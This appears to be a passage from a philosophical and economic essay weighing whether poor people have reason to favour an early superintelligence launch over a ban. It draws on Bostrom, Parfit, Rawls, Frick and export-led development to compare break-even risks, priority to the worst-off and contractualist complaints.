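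Under logarithmic utility, a tenfold rise in income adds 2.30 to the value of both the poor person's life and the rich person's. Their break-even risks differ only because the model assigns a value of 1.39 to the poor person's present life and 5.30 to the rich person's, an assumption the poor person would reject. If both lives were worth 5.30 now, both people would break even at 30 per cent.

A defender of the inference can reply that the model compares each person's life only with that person's own possible future, so it doesn't imply that anyone may sacrifice a poor person to save a rich one. Poverty also makes life worse, which is the main reason to end it.

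The reply is stronger with a coefficient of 2, because a tenfold rise in income then adds far more to a poor person's life than to a rich person's. If the poor person's present life were valued at 0.995, the same as the rich person's, and she still gained 0.225 from the extra income, her break-even risk would fall only from 23 to 18 per cent. So a defender can respect the value of poor people's lives and still think they should accept more risk than rich people, provided that the benefit of extra money falls quickly as people get richer and that a large share of the gains would reach the poor.

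### Where life stops being worth living

Poor people's break-even risks are also sensitive to the zero point, which nobody has a good way to measure. The table gives break-even risks for a tenfold rise in income.

| Zero point, per year | $1,000 a year, logarithmic | $50,000 a year, logarithmic | $1,000 a year, coefficient of 2 | $50,000 a year, coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 27% | 9% | 0.2% |
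| $250 | 62% | 30% | 23% | 0.45% |
| $500 | 77% | 33% | 47% | 0.9% |

With logarithmic utility, raising the zero point from $100 to $500 adds six percentage points to the rich person's break-even risk and 27 to the poor person's. The model is therefore least reliable for poor people, whose supposed willingness to take risks it is meant to explain. At a zero point of $712, the average yearly consumption of people in extreme poverty, it would imply that someone with that consumption should accept any risk short of certain death.

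People's behaviour is better evidence of how much they value their lives than an assumed zero point. Very poor people go to great lengths to stay alive and to save their children, which suggests that they value their lives far above zero. Some also take serious risks for money, for example by working in unsafe mines or crossing the Mediterranean in small boats, which supports the idea that poverty makes gambles more attractive. But miners and migrants choose these risks themselves and usually expect to keep what they earn. Their chance of death is far below 62 per cent, and if they die, their families usually survive.

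### Children and community

An AI catastrophe would kill the family too. Jones's model does not account for this difference, because it treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people see the first as worse, and that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

Concern for children does not necessarily lower a person's break-even risk. If a mother cares about her two children as much as herself, she has three lives to lose instead of one, but success would also improve all three. If they would all gain in the same proportion, her break-even risk stays at 62 per cent. It falls if she thinks gambling with her children's lives is wrong, or if she expects them to do well without superintelligence.

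People also care about things that extinction would destroy and that a rise in income would not improve, such as the survival of their family line, their language or their village. If the woman on $1,000 values these as much as her own present life, then under logarithmic utility they add 1.39 to the value of survival, with or without the higher income. Her break-even risk for a tenfold rise in income falls from 62 to 45 per cent. For a 50 per cent rise, it falls from 23 to 13 per cent.

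Poor people's ties to family and community weaken the claim that they have little to lose. A person with almost no money may depend on neighbours and relatives for food, credit and care in old age, and much of what makes her life good may not show up in her income. Rich people have families and communities too, so these ties are no reason to think poor people should be more cautious than rich people.

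### Accepting a risk and wanting speed

A break-even risk such as Bostrom's 97 per cent comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so even a very high one is a reason to oppose a permanent ban but not a temporary one.

Bostrom's timing model can include the change in income. This example assumes that people have 40 years of life left with or without superintelligence, that their incomes change only if a launch succeeds, and that safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 per cent a year. The best time to launch is then when the risk has fallen to about a fifth of the break-even risk, which is the highest risk a person would accept if the only alternative were never launching. With logarithmic utility, the break-even risk is 62 per cent for the woman on $1,000 who would receive a tenfold rise, but she should wait until the risk is 12 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per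 cent, she should wait about 14 years.

If her income would rise by only 50%, she should wait about 23 years, slightly longer than the 20 years that are best for a rich person whose income would rise tenfold. With a coefficient of 2, her best wait is 23 years for a tenfold rise and 31 years for a 50% rise, while the rich person's is about 60. Better health would shorten her wait. With logarithmic utility, it would be about 16 years if her income would rise by 50% and she would also live for 60 more years instead of 40.

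## The argument that priority to the worst-off favours speed

The best launch date for a poor person may differ from the best date for a rich person, but a treaty or law has to set one date for everyone. Judging a ban therefore requires weighing some people's interests against others'. Many people think benefits to the worse off should count for more, and Bostrom uses this idea to argue for an earlier launch than equal weighting would support.

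### What priority means

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) starts *Equality or Priority?* with a choice that Thomas Nagel imagined. A parent has one healthy, happy child and another with a painful handicap. The family could move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. The first child would gain more from the suburb than the second would from the city. Nagel still thinks helping the second child is more urgent, though other considerations might outweigh that urgency.

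The principle behind this judgement is that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit called this the Priority View, and philosophers now usually call it prioritarianism.

A simple example shows how prioritarianism differs from similar views. Suppose that under a ten-year ban a poor woman would have 40 units of lifetime well-being and a rich man would have 80. The table compares the ban with four other outcomes. The last column uses a common prioritarian formula, which adds the square roots of people's well-being so that each further unit a person gains counts for less.

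| Outcome | Poor woman | Rich man | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban | 40 | 80 | 120 | 15.27 |
| Early launch that helps her | 47 | 72 | 119 | 15.34 |
| Early launch that harms her | 33 | 88 | 121 | 15.13 |
| He loses and she gains nothing | 40 | 60 | 100 | 14.07 |
| She gains a little and he loses a lot | 41 | 50 | 91 | 13.47 |

Utilitarians want the largest total, so they prefer the ban to the early launch, which would give her 7 more units but him 8 fewer. Prioritarians prefer the launch because she is worse off. Utilitarians often favour the poor too, but only because extra money usually benefits them more, and the units in the table already include that effect. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a rich man who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home. Even if $100 would benefit him as much as it would benefit a poor person, a prioritarian would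 give it to the poor person.

Egalitarians object to the gap between people. For them, the outcome in which he loses 20 units and she gains nothing is better than the ban in one respect, because the gap shrinks from 40 to 20. Parfit thought this a serious problem for egalitarians, since nobody is better off. In the later *Another Defence of the Priority View*, he imagined Europeans and Americans before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, and denied that it would be bad for the Europeans if the Americans, unknown to them, had better lives. Temkin (2003), in *Equality, priority or what?*, argues that concern for the worse off cannot replace concern about inequality.

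Some people would give the worst-off absolute priority, and John Rawls held a version of this view meant for a society's basic institutions. They would accept the last outcome in the table, where she gains one unit and he loses 30. Under the square-root formula, his loss far outweighs her gain. All these comparisons assume that the outcomes are certain and leave aside how priority applies to gambles.

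### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom reaches his conclusion in five steps:

1. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a catastrophe, and more to gain from success, than people who are young, healthy and comfortable.
2. Old and sick people are also more likely to die before safety work has improved the odds.
3. The best launch date for these groups is therefore earlier than the best date for everyone else.
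4. These groups are worse off, so their interests deserve extra weight.
5. The best date for society as a whole is therefore earlier than it would be if everyone's interests counted equally.

Bostrom notes one small effect that favours delay. If an old woman's interests include her grandchildren's welfare, giving extra weight to her interests also gives extra weight to their welfare, and they have more time to wait.

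The fourth step favours speed only if an early launch is better for poor people. Giving extra weight to the worse off makes their interests count for more, whatever those interests are. Under the square-root formula in the table, an early launch is better if it would raise the poor woman's well-being to 47 and worse if it would lower it to 33. As the earlier calculations showed, it is doubtful that an early launch is better for poor people if they would receive few of the benefits. Whether it is better also depends on how long they can expect to live.

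### Whether poor people have fewer years left

A baby born in Nigeria in 2026 can expect to live 55 years at current death rates, and one born in Monaco almost 87, as Visic reports in *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026*. But poorer countries have younger populations. In Niger 46 per cent of people are under 15, compared with 11 per cent in Japan, according to *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*. A young person where life expectancy is low may have more years left than a middle-aged person where it is high, and so be better able to wait for superintelligence.

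Bostrom replies that the youth of poorer populations narrows the gap in remaining years of life but doesn't close it. Life tables contradict this for several countries. The figures below come from the United Nations' *Life expectancy at specified ages for each sex*, and each row shows life expectancy at a round age close to the country's median. The last column applies Bostrom's timing formula to the average of the two sexes, assuming a starting risk of 50 per cent, safety progress of 10 per cent a year and full benefits for everyone.

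| Country | Age | Years left, men | Years left, women | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi (2018) | 20 | 49.2 | 53.5 | 11.4 years |
| India (2014–18) | 30 | 42.4 | 45.2 | 10.1 years |
| United States (2021) | 40 | 36.4 | 40.9 | 9.1 years |
| Japan (2021) | 50 | 32.9 | 38.6 | 8.5 years |

A typical person in Malawi, where most people are extremely poor, has about 15 more years left than a typical person in Japan. A single age represents a whole population only crudely, and COVID had lowered American life expectancy in 2021, but neither problem is large enough to reverse the order. Bostrom supports his reply partly by citing Sanderson and Scherbov's *Average remaining lifetimes can increase as human populations age*, but that paper uses data from Germany, Japan and the United States, so it cannot show how rich countries compare with poor ones.

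His reply does fit some places. In Eswatini in 2007, when HIV was killing many young adults, a 20-year-old man could expect to live another 31.5 years and a woman of the same age another 35. Western Africa has some of the world's lowest life expectancies today, but a 15-year-old there can expect about 51 more years.

*Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* puts the average age at death in 2023 at 38 for women and about 36 for men in sub-Saharan Africa, against 81 and 75 in high-income countries. The African averages are low partly because so many children die and partly because the region has few old people, so they do not mean that an adult there should expect to die in their thirties.

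A young population also loses a smaller share of its people during a wait. About 1.3 per cent of Japan's population dies each year, roughly twice the proportion in India. So the second step of Bostrom's argument, that some people cannot wait for better odds, applies to a larger share of people in rich, old countries than in many poor, young ones. Within a single country, it applies more to the poor, who tend to die sooner than rich people of the same age.

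Bostrom could fall back on the first step, since a Malawian's life has more room to improve. Whether that outweighs her youth depends on how much she values future years. If all years count equally, her best wait in his model stays at about 11 years however good life after success would be, because the length of that life already dominates the calculation. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, quality matters much more. If both lives would become twice as good, the best wait is 7.8 years for the Malawian and 6.2 for the Japanese person. If hers would instead become ten times as good, her best wait falls to 4.9 years. She should want an earlier date than the Japanese person only if her life would become more than about 3.4 times as good while the other still became twice as good. That is possible for someone in extreme poverty, but only if most of the benefits would reach her.

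### Four ways to count a lifespan

Giving priority to the worst-off also requires deciding who they are, and a short life is one of the worst misfortunes a person can have. Bostrom describes four ways to take lifespan into account.

| What counts | Who is worse off, other things equal | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Years remaining | Old people | Earlier |
| Years already lived | Young people | Later |
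| Total years | People whose whole lives will be short | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| A full life of about 70 years | People who might die before 70 | Much later |

Counting the years that remain supports Bostrom's conclusion most directly, because it gives the most weight to those who gain most from speed. Counting years already lived has the opposite effect, and he rejects it with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill them both at 30. There is one dose of medicine, which would let whoever takes it live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim to the dose just because he has lived fewer years.

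Measured by total years of life, the two patients are equally badly off, since both would die at 30. Bostrom thinks this measure favours speed in rich countries, where people now around 80 will have the shortest lives overall. He expects younger people to benefit from decades of medical progress, and people much older than 80 have already outlived most of their generation. This ranking depends on his forecast of progress. If death rates stayed as they are, a person's expected total would rise with every year survived. United Nations figures give a life expectancy of 64 for a newborn boy in Malawi, 69 for a man of 20 and 79 for a man of 60. At those rates the youngest Malawians are the worst off, and most of them could wait many years.

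A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would change the ranking again. Suppose that in 30 years other research produced a treatment that let people live to 200. People who died before then would be far worse off in total years than those who lived to receive it, so a prioritarian would give them extra weight. Bostrom infers that this would favour an earlier launch. If the treatment took another 20 years to reach poor countries, many more poor people would miss it, which would strengthen the case for speed on their behalf, provided that superintelligence would reach them sooner.

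The fourth measure, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", assumes that dying before about 70 is bad but that living much longer adds little, which greatly reduces the benefit superintelligence could offer. Suppose success would give a baby 1,400 years of life instead of 55. If all those years count, her break-even risk is 1 − 55/1,400, or 96 per cent. If years after 70 count for nothing, it is 1 − 55/70, or 21 per cent. Someone who would reach 70 anyway should then accept no risk for a longer life, though a better life might still justify some.

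Bostrom thinks the full cup seems plausible only because old age now usually brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence. If a treatment restored youthful health, and a person's friends and family also lived on, he sees no reason why her years should stop being valuable at 70. He adds that old people value their lives more than others assume. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who would make decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. Surviving patients who were asked again a year later were willing to give up even less.

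This is good evidence that a year of life at 85 can be very valuable to the person who lives it, but it does not settle whether an 85-year-old has as strong a claim to another year as someone who will otherwise die at 20.

### The fair innings argument

Health economists and philosophers have debated that second issue for decades, because hospitals cannot treat everyone. *Intergenerational Equity*, by the economist Alan Williams (1997), explores the idea that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings", a normal span of health that people often put at 70 years. People who die before reaching it seem "cheated", and those who live beyond it are "living on borrowed time". The idea concerns outcomes, so a woman who dies at 30 has missed her fair innings however much her government spent on her care.

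The philosopher John Harris proposed a limited version of the fair innings argument, which Wagland discusses in *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life*. Under Harris's rule, doctors should not prolong the lives of people in or near old age if they can do so only by making younger people worse off. Launching early for the sake of the old would come close to breaking this rule. If the risk of death from a launch starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting ten years would reduce it to 17 per cent. Launching at once would therefore add 33 percentage points to every child's risk of death to help people who would otherwise die within the decade. The rule gives no reason to make a 30-year-old with tuberculosis wait, since she is not near old age either.

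A cure for ageing might undermine the idea of a fair innings. *The fair innings argument and increasing life spans* (2008) argues that if medicine could slow ageing, nobody could deny people care on the ground that they had outlived a normal span. But this argument concerns how to share an existing treatment, and does not show that a society should risk its children's lives to obtain one.

Bostrom points out that a fair innings, unlike the full cup, would grow with the normal lifespan. If people usually lived to 500, someone who died at 75 would have missed most of her fair innings. A successful launch whose benefits stayed in rich countries could therefore leave a Malawian farmer further from a fair innings than she is today, even if it lengthened her life by several years. A prioritarian would count those extra years as a gain, however long people elsewhere lived.

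### Who the worst-off are

The measures differ most for an old person in a rich country. A Japanese woman of 80 has about 12 years left, while a Malawian woman of 20 has 53.5. If the risks are the same as before and all years count equally, the best wait is about 16 months for the Japanese woman and nearly 12 years for the Malawian. Suppose a prioritarian weighted each woman in inverse proportion to her years. If only remaining years counted, the Japanese woman would have more than four times the Malawian's weight, and the best date would move towards hers. If total years counted, the Malawian would have about 25 per cent more weight, because she can expect to live to 73 and the Japanese woman to 92. Including income and health would increase the Malawian's weight further. It is hard to believe that the woman who has already had a long, comfortable life is the worse off, so a plausible form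 of priority cannot depend on remaining years alone.

A child who will die before the age of five is among the worst off on almost any view, and she fits Bostrom's argument best. If she would otherwise die at three, she would lose very little in a catastrophe. Suppose that an early launch would raise her lifetime well-being from 3 units to 60. A utilitarian would accept this even if it reduced a rich man's well-being from 80 to just over 23. The square-root formula would allow his well-being to fall to about 9. But help has to arrive before she dies, and new drugs would come too late for a one-year-old who already has severe malaria. Parents also usually cannot know in advance whether their child will die, so most parents in Niger who gambled on an early launch would be risking the life of a child who would have grown up.

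The worst-off might also include people whom superintelligence itself would impoverish. A garment worker in Bangladesh might lose her job to machines and receive nothing from their owners. This would resemble the third outcome in the table, in which the poor woman falls to 33 units and the rich man rises to 88. A utilitarian would accept that launch because the total rises by one unit, but a prioritarian would prefer the ban, for the same reason that Bostrom gives for speed. Some of the people impoverished might not be poor today. If an office worker in Manila lost her income for good, she could end up worse off than many people now in extreme poverty, and a prioritarian would then give her interests more weight than theirs.

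Many of the children who would die during a ban, and many of the workers whom automation would impoverish, are not yet born. Five years into a ban, every child who died before the age of five would have been born after it began. A worldwide ban would also change when people met and had children, so most of those children would never have existed without it. The person-affecting view in Bostrom's paper does not count them. An opponent of a ban who appeals to their deaths therefore needs a wider view. If that view also counts the generations whom extinction would prevent, it supports a much longer wait. But one can care about everyone who will actually be born without regretting the absence of people who never will be. That view gives full weight to both the young children who would die during a ban and the future workers whom it would save from destitution.

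## Priority, risk and individual complaints

Building superintelligence is a gamble, and prioritarians disagree about how to give extra weight to the worse off when nobody knows how people's lives will turn out. Ex ante prioritarians work out each person's expected well-being before the gamble, then give more weight to people whose expected well-being is low. Ex post prioritarians give more weight to the people who are worse off in each possible outcome, then average across the outcomes according to their probability.

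### A gamble that divides prioritarians

Suppose that everyone is 20 and would live to 60 under a ban. If developers build superintelligence, there is a 70 per cent chance that everyone lives to 80 and a 30 per cent chance that everyone dies immediately. For simplicity, assume that well-being depends only on length of life.

Each person's expected lifespan is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 years with superintelligence and 60 years under the ban. Ex ante prioritarians therefore favour building superintelligence, however much weight they give to the worse off. Ex post prioritarians who use the square-root formula favour the ban, because they score a life under it at √60 = 7.75 and building superintelligence at 0.7 × √80 + 0.3 × √20 = 7.60.

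The answers differ because ex post prioritarians give extra weight to the years that people would lose by dying young. Compared with living to 60, dying at 20 loses 40 years and living to 80 gains 20, so the loss is twice the gain. If a life's value is the square root of its length, the loss is 2.7 times the gain. The break-even risk is therefore 33 per cent on the ex ante view and 27 per cent on the ex post view, and the two views disagree only when the risk lies between those figures.

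The two views agree when the gain from success is much larger. If success let everyone live to 1,400, building superintelligence would score 27.5 on the ex post view, and the break-even risks on the two views would be 97 and 90 per cent. At a 30 per cent risk, both views favour building if success would let people live to at least 84. The choice of view therefore matters little for anyone who would receive a cure for ageing, but it could matter for poor people who would gain only a decade or two.

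This result depends on how strong the priority is. Someone who scored a life as minus one divided by its length would not accept a risk above one third in this example, however long people would live after a success.

### When everyone shares the risk

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object to giving priority to the worse outcomes within a single person's prospects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) explains their objection with a patient, Anandi, who will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability. Doctors must treat her before they know which. Treatment for the severe impairment would leave her well-being at 4 if she develops the severe impairment and at 7 if she develops the slight one. Treatment for the slight impairment would leave it at 2 if she develops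 the severe impairment and at 10 if she develops the slight one.

Treating the slight impairment gives Anandi a higher expected well-being, 6 instead of 5.5, but the square-root formula favours treating the severe one. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the doctors could justify the better gamble to her, because she is the one who might gain or lose from it. The doctors could not use this justification if the impairments belonged to different people, because one would then lose for the other's benefit.

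The gamble on superintelligence in the example is like Anandi's, because either everyone would live to 80 or everyone would die. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) argues that a society in which everyone will end up equally well off should decide as one person would. Fleurbaey's method finds, for each possible outcome, the equal lifespan that would be as good as the actual distribution, then averages these lifespans, weighted by probability. Here they are 80 and 20, and the weighted average is 62, so he would favour building superintelligence.

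His method gives a different answer when the gamble creates losers. Suppose two equally large blocs of countries are competing for control of superintelligence, and each has an even chance of winning. People in the winning bloc would live to 100 and people in the losing bloc to 24. Everyone's life expectancy is 62 years, so ex ante prioritarians still favour building superintelligence. But by his method, whichever bloc won, the outcome would be only as good as everyone living to about 55, which is worse than the ban.

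| What superintelligence would bring | Ex ante | Ex post | Fleurbaey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance that all live to 80, 30% that all die at 20 | Build | Ban | Build |
| 70% chance that all live to 1,400, 30% that all die at 20 | Build | Build | Build |
| Half live to 100 and half to 24, with an even chance of being in either half | Build | Ban | Ban |

Fleurbaey gives a similar example in which climate change will badly hurt either the tropics or the far north and south. He finds it strange to call this harmless because everyone's prospects are as good as before. According to *Welfare-Based Ex Post Egalitarianism*, the legal scholars Adler and Sanchirico also think policymakers should care how equal people's lives turn out, not just how equal their prospects are.

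Prioritarians can't avoid this conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that they can't always choose what is better for everyone in expectation and also always choose what will turn out better whatever happens. Fleurbaey's method has another, odd drawback, since its ranking can depend on the well-being of people the choice cannot affect, such as the long dead.

The conflict may matter less for poor people than the table suggests, because they can often guess which side they would be on. If the richer bloc had a 90 per cent chance of winning, people in the poorer bloc could expect to live only to about 32. Ex ante prioritarians would then favour the ban too.

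Parfit defends the ex post view even when everyone shares the risk. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, he imagines two strangers, Tom and Ted, who are equally likely to both be very badly off, at level 10, or both be very well off, at level 80. Someone must choose between a benefit that would raise them to 20 if they are badly off and one that would raise them to 91 if they are well off. Parfit would choose the smaller benefit, although it gives both men a slightly lower expected level, because it would come when they needed it more. His example assumes that nobody can find out what Tom and Ted would prefer. People can say what they think of a gamble on superintelligence, so his argument is weaker if most of them would want to take it.

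Two other considerations support the ban in the original example. First, the comparison of 62 years with 60 leaves out the later generations that extinction would prevent. Fleurbaey suspects that people want to avoid shared catastrophes above all else only because they worry about later generations, but he assumes in his model that those generations are already included. Second, the comparison assumes that expected years correctly measure what a gamble is worth to a person. If people were cautious about their own lives, and valued gambles by the expected square root of their lifespan, all of them would prefer the ban for their own sake.

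### The difference principle and maximin

Rawls's difference principle holds that social and economic inequalities are just only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He compared it with maximin, the rule of choosing, under uncertainty, the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The two can lead to different conclusions about a ban.

Rawls treated the least advantaged as a group and judged their position by the lifetime prospects of a typical member. Suppose again that poor people would live to 60 under a ban and that launching superintelligence carries a 30 per cent risk of killing everyone at 20. If success would let poor people live to 80, their life expectancy rises to 62 and the difference principle favours a launch. If success would let them live only to 70, their life expectancy falls to 55 and the principle favours the ban, even if rich people would live to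 1,400. The principle favours a launch only if success would let poor people live beyond about 77.

Maximin seems to favour a ban more clearly, because universal death is the worst outcome of a launch, but it may not decide between them if it compares only the worst-off person in each outcome. About 6,300 babies die every day in their first month, some within minutes of birth. A baby who dies that soon under a ban fares no better than if a failed launch had killed her at that moment.

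A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on. It would rank a ban above a failed launch, because the failed launch would kill every baby born that day, whereas only a small fraction of them would die under a ban. But someone who always chose the option with the better worst outcome would reject a launch even if its chance of failure were one in a billion. Leximin also gives the worst-off absolute priority when nothing is uncertain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would require preventing a chronically ill man's headaches from getting slightly worse instead of curing many other people of the same illness.

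In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls recommends maximin only for unusual choices, in which people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and extinction is hard to accept. But a ban doesn't guarantee poor people a satisfactory minimum, so Rawls's argument for caution suits them less well than it suits comfortable people. A retired teacher in Denmark might care little about having more than she has now, while a labourer in Bihar whose children are malnourished has good reason to care a great deal.

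In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls also declined to extend the difference principle from a single society to the whole world, and proposed a more limited duty to help societies that cannot yet govern themselves well. Other philosophers think the global economy already connects people closely enough for the principle to apply worldwide, and a superintelligence that reshaped every country's economy would strengthen their case.

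Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be. The economist John Harsanyi thought that such people, with an equal chance of being anyone, would want to maximise average well-being. In the original example, this would mean building superintelligence. Parfit objects in *Another Defence of the Priority View* that someone who bears a great burden for other people's benefit can reasonably reject this justification, even if she would have accepted the odds without knowing who she was.

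### Complaints against a ban and against a launch

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, a theory in which an action is right if it can be justified to every individual. Contractualists compare the strongest complaint any one person has against each option, without adding up weaker complaints. They would save one woman from death before sparing any number of people a mild headache.

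Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates the disagreement with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed, but about 1,000 would probably die.

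Scanlon originally took an ex post approach, judging a choice by the complaints of its eventual victims. Someone would almost certainly die after receiving the riskier vaccine, and death is worse than a paralysed leg, so he would have chosen the vaccine that paralyses. Frick discounts each complaint by the probability of the harm. A 0.1 per cent risk of death gives each child a weaker complaint than certain paralysis does, so Frick would choose the riskier vaccine, as would a parent who thought only of their own child. Scanlon has since changed his position and credited Frick's work.

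Suppose that a patient in Lyon will die of motor neurone disease in a year, and a healthy woman of 20 in Malawi has 50 years left. Launching superintelligence now would give each of them 60 more years if it succeeded and kill both if it failed, and the alternative is a permanent ban. At a 30 per cent risk of failure, each could expect 42 more years from a launch. The patient would therefore lose 41 expected years under the ban, and the Malawian would lose eight under the launch. The patient has the stronger complaint, so Frick's approach favours the launch.

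The patient's complaint continues to outweigh the Malawian's until the risk reaches 57.5 per cent. This would be true even if billions of people were in the Malawian's position and only one in the patient's, because contractualists do not add complaints together. If they did, the billions' combined losses would outweigh the patient's once the risk passed about 17 per cent. Contractualism, which is meant to protect individuals from being sacrificed, could therefore allow one dying person's claim to justify risking everyone's life.

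Frick acknowledges a similar problem. In another example, a rescue could save Jones, a miner stuck underground, but the same money could reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Frick would save Jones, although the safety work would save two lives on average. If the safety work would protect 1,000 miners and save 20 lives on average, he thinks his theory "goes too far" and that contractualists should also consider the total loss of life. Rüger replies that a theory is not worth much if its defenders turn to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer.

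The ex post approach has a different difficulty. The riskier vaccine would almost certainly kill someone, but a launch with a 10 per cent risk of extinction would probably kill nobody. During a long ban, by contrast, people whom a successful launch would have saved will almost certainly die. Contractualists who considered only near-certain complaints would count the deaths from waiting and ignore the risk of extinction. Rüger thinks they should consider how likely the deaths are. That avoids the mistake, but they would still need a way to compare a probable complaint with a possible one.

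*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only by objective risk, and not by people's ignorance. On this view, if a finished AI system already has a flaw that will make it kill everyone, its victims have a full-strength complaint even if its developers put the risk at 10 per cent, because launching it makes those deaths certain. The view distinguishes bad luck from a defect that the developers failed to find, but nobody could use it to decide whether to launch a system without first finding out if it was safe.

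### Harming and failing to help

In the comparison between the patient and the Malawian, a year lost to a launch counts the same as a year lost to waiting. But most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. In an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver hurrying to save five people from a rising tide may leave another person unrescued on the way, but may not run over someone trapped on the road. A failed launch would kill people who would otherwise have lived, whereas a ban would leave people to die of diseases its supporters did not cause.

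Opponents of a ban can answer that by prohibiting superintelligence, a government forcibly stops other people from building something that might save lives. It therefore bears some blame, they can say, as someone who holds back a lifeguard does. But stopping a rescuer is sometimes permissible. A police officer may stop an ambulance from driving along a crowded pavement, even if the patient inside then dies. Which case a ban more closely resembles depends on how much danger launching superintelligence would create for others.

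A launch differs from Foot's case because the people at risk might also benefit. The table shows the highest risk at which the patient's complaint still outweighs the Malawian's, for different weights given to causing harm. In the last column, success would add nothing to the Malawian's life.

| Weight on a year lost through a launch | She would gain ten years from success | She would gain nothing from success |
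|---|---|---|
| Same as a year lost through waiting | 57.5% | 54% |
| Three times as much | 37% | 28% |
| Ten times as much | 24% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 17% | 0% |

If the risk is below 17 per cent, a woman who would gain ten years of life from success can expect to live longer with a launch than without one, so she can't complain of an expected loss. A woman who would gain nothing is like the person on the road, because she would bear the risk only for other people's benefit. The difference between harming and failing to help therefore supports a ban most strongly on behalf of poor people who would not receive the benefits.

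Compensation is another reason to treat the two kinds of loss differently. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that Frick's approach cannot explain why people harmed by useful but risky practices are owed anything afterwards. If they are owed compensation, it matters that extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive it. Governments could partly compensate poor people for what they lose under a ban by funding, for instance, bed nets and clinics, though this would do little for the patient in Lyon.

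### Identified and statistical victims

The patient's complaint is strong partly because everyone knows she will die. Many of the people who would die during a ban are statistical victims, meaning that we can predict how many will die but not who. If one in ten children in a district will die before the age of five, each child has a 10 per cent risk. On Frick's approach, each has a much weaker complaint than a child with a fatal diagnosis, even though many children in the district will die.

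Rüger argues that not knowing who the victim is should not make so much difference. He imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either kill Zeta, whose box is weak, or leave the other 25 with a minor disfigurement. Contractualists would save Zeta. If the boxes were opaque, nobody would know who was in the weak one. Each hostage would then have slightly better prospects if the villain shot at the weak box, with an expected 9.62 instead of 9.52 on a scale where full health is 10. Frick's approach would therefore allow the killing, although one person would still die to spare 25 others a minor injury.

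Priority for identified victims would also tend to favour rich people. Patients become identifiable when they get a diagnosis, and people in rich countries are far more likely to get one. A man in Geneva with early pancreatic cancer may learn from a scan that he will probably die of it. A man in rural Chad with the same tumour may never have a scan, so his known risk is only the average for his age. Both men need a cure equally, and if the first man's claim counted for more, it would be because he had better medical care.

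## What automation does to growth through factory and service exports

A successful superintelligence could lower some poor people's incomes by doing the work they now sell. The harm could also reach well beyond the workers it replaced. Many of the countries that escaped mass poverty in the past half-century did it by selling cheap labour to richer countries, first through factories and more recently by phone and internet. If machines became cheaper than the cheapest workers, countries that are still poor could not take the same route. A ban might keep that route open for longer, but it would not protect workers from the machines it still allowed.

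### How cheap labour has reduced poverty

A poor country has little capital and few specialists, but many people who will work for low wages. Its factories can grow by exporting simple goods before local customers become richer. Workers leave small farms, where an extra worker adds little to the harvest, for jobs in which they produce several times as much. Exports bring in foreign currency for machinery and taxes for schools, and managers and workers learn skills that help them make more complex goods. As factories compete for staff, wages rise and the simplest work moves to a poorer country.

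*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) describes export-led growth as the one development model with a record of great success over the past 50 years. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to concentrate on growing rice, which it already did well. Its government saw that nobody had ever become rich by growing rice, and chose industry instead.

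Bangladesh learned the garment trade partly from South Korea. In 1979 a new Bangladeshi company, Desh, sent about 130 employees to train with the Korean manufacturer Daewoo, and many of them later left to start or run other garment firms. The industry grew to employ about four million people, most of them women, and to supply more than four fifths of the country's exports. Extreme poverty, by the World Bank's poverty line at the time, fell from 44 per cent in 1991 to 15 per cent in 2016.

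Vietnam began opening its economy in 1986. A trade agreement that took effect in 2001 cut the average American tariff on its goods from about 23 per cent to under 3 per cent, and exports of clothes and shoes surged. Samsung began making phones there in 2009, and electronics have since overtaken clothing as an export. Extreme poverty fell from about half the population in the early 1990s to about 2 per cent in 2018.

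Exports were only part of the cause. Vietnamese farmers also gained control of their land, and Bangladeshi families received money from relatives working in the Gulf. Factory work could be deadly, as when the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh killed more than 1,100 people. But the wages helped many people who never entered a factory, because workers sent money home and farmers had to pay more to keep labourers.

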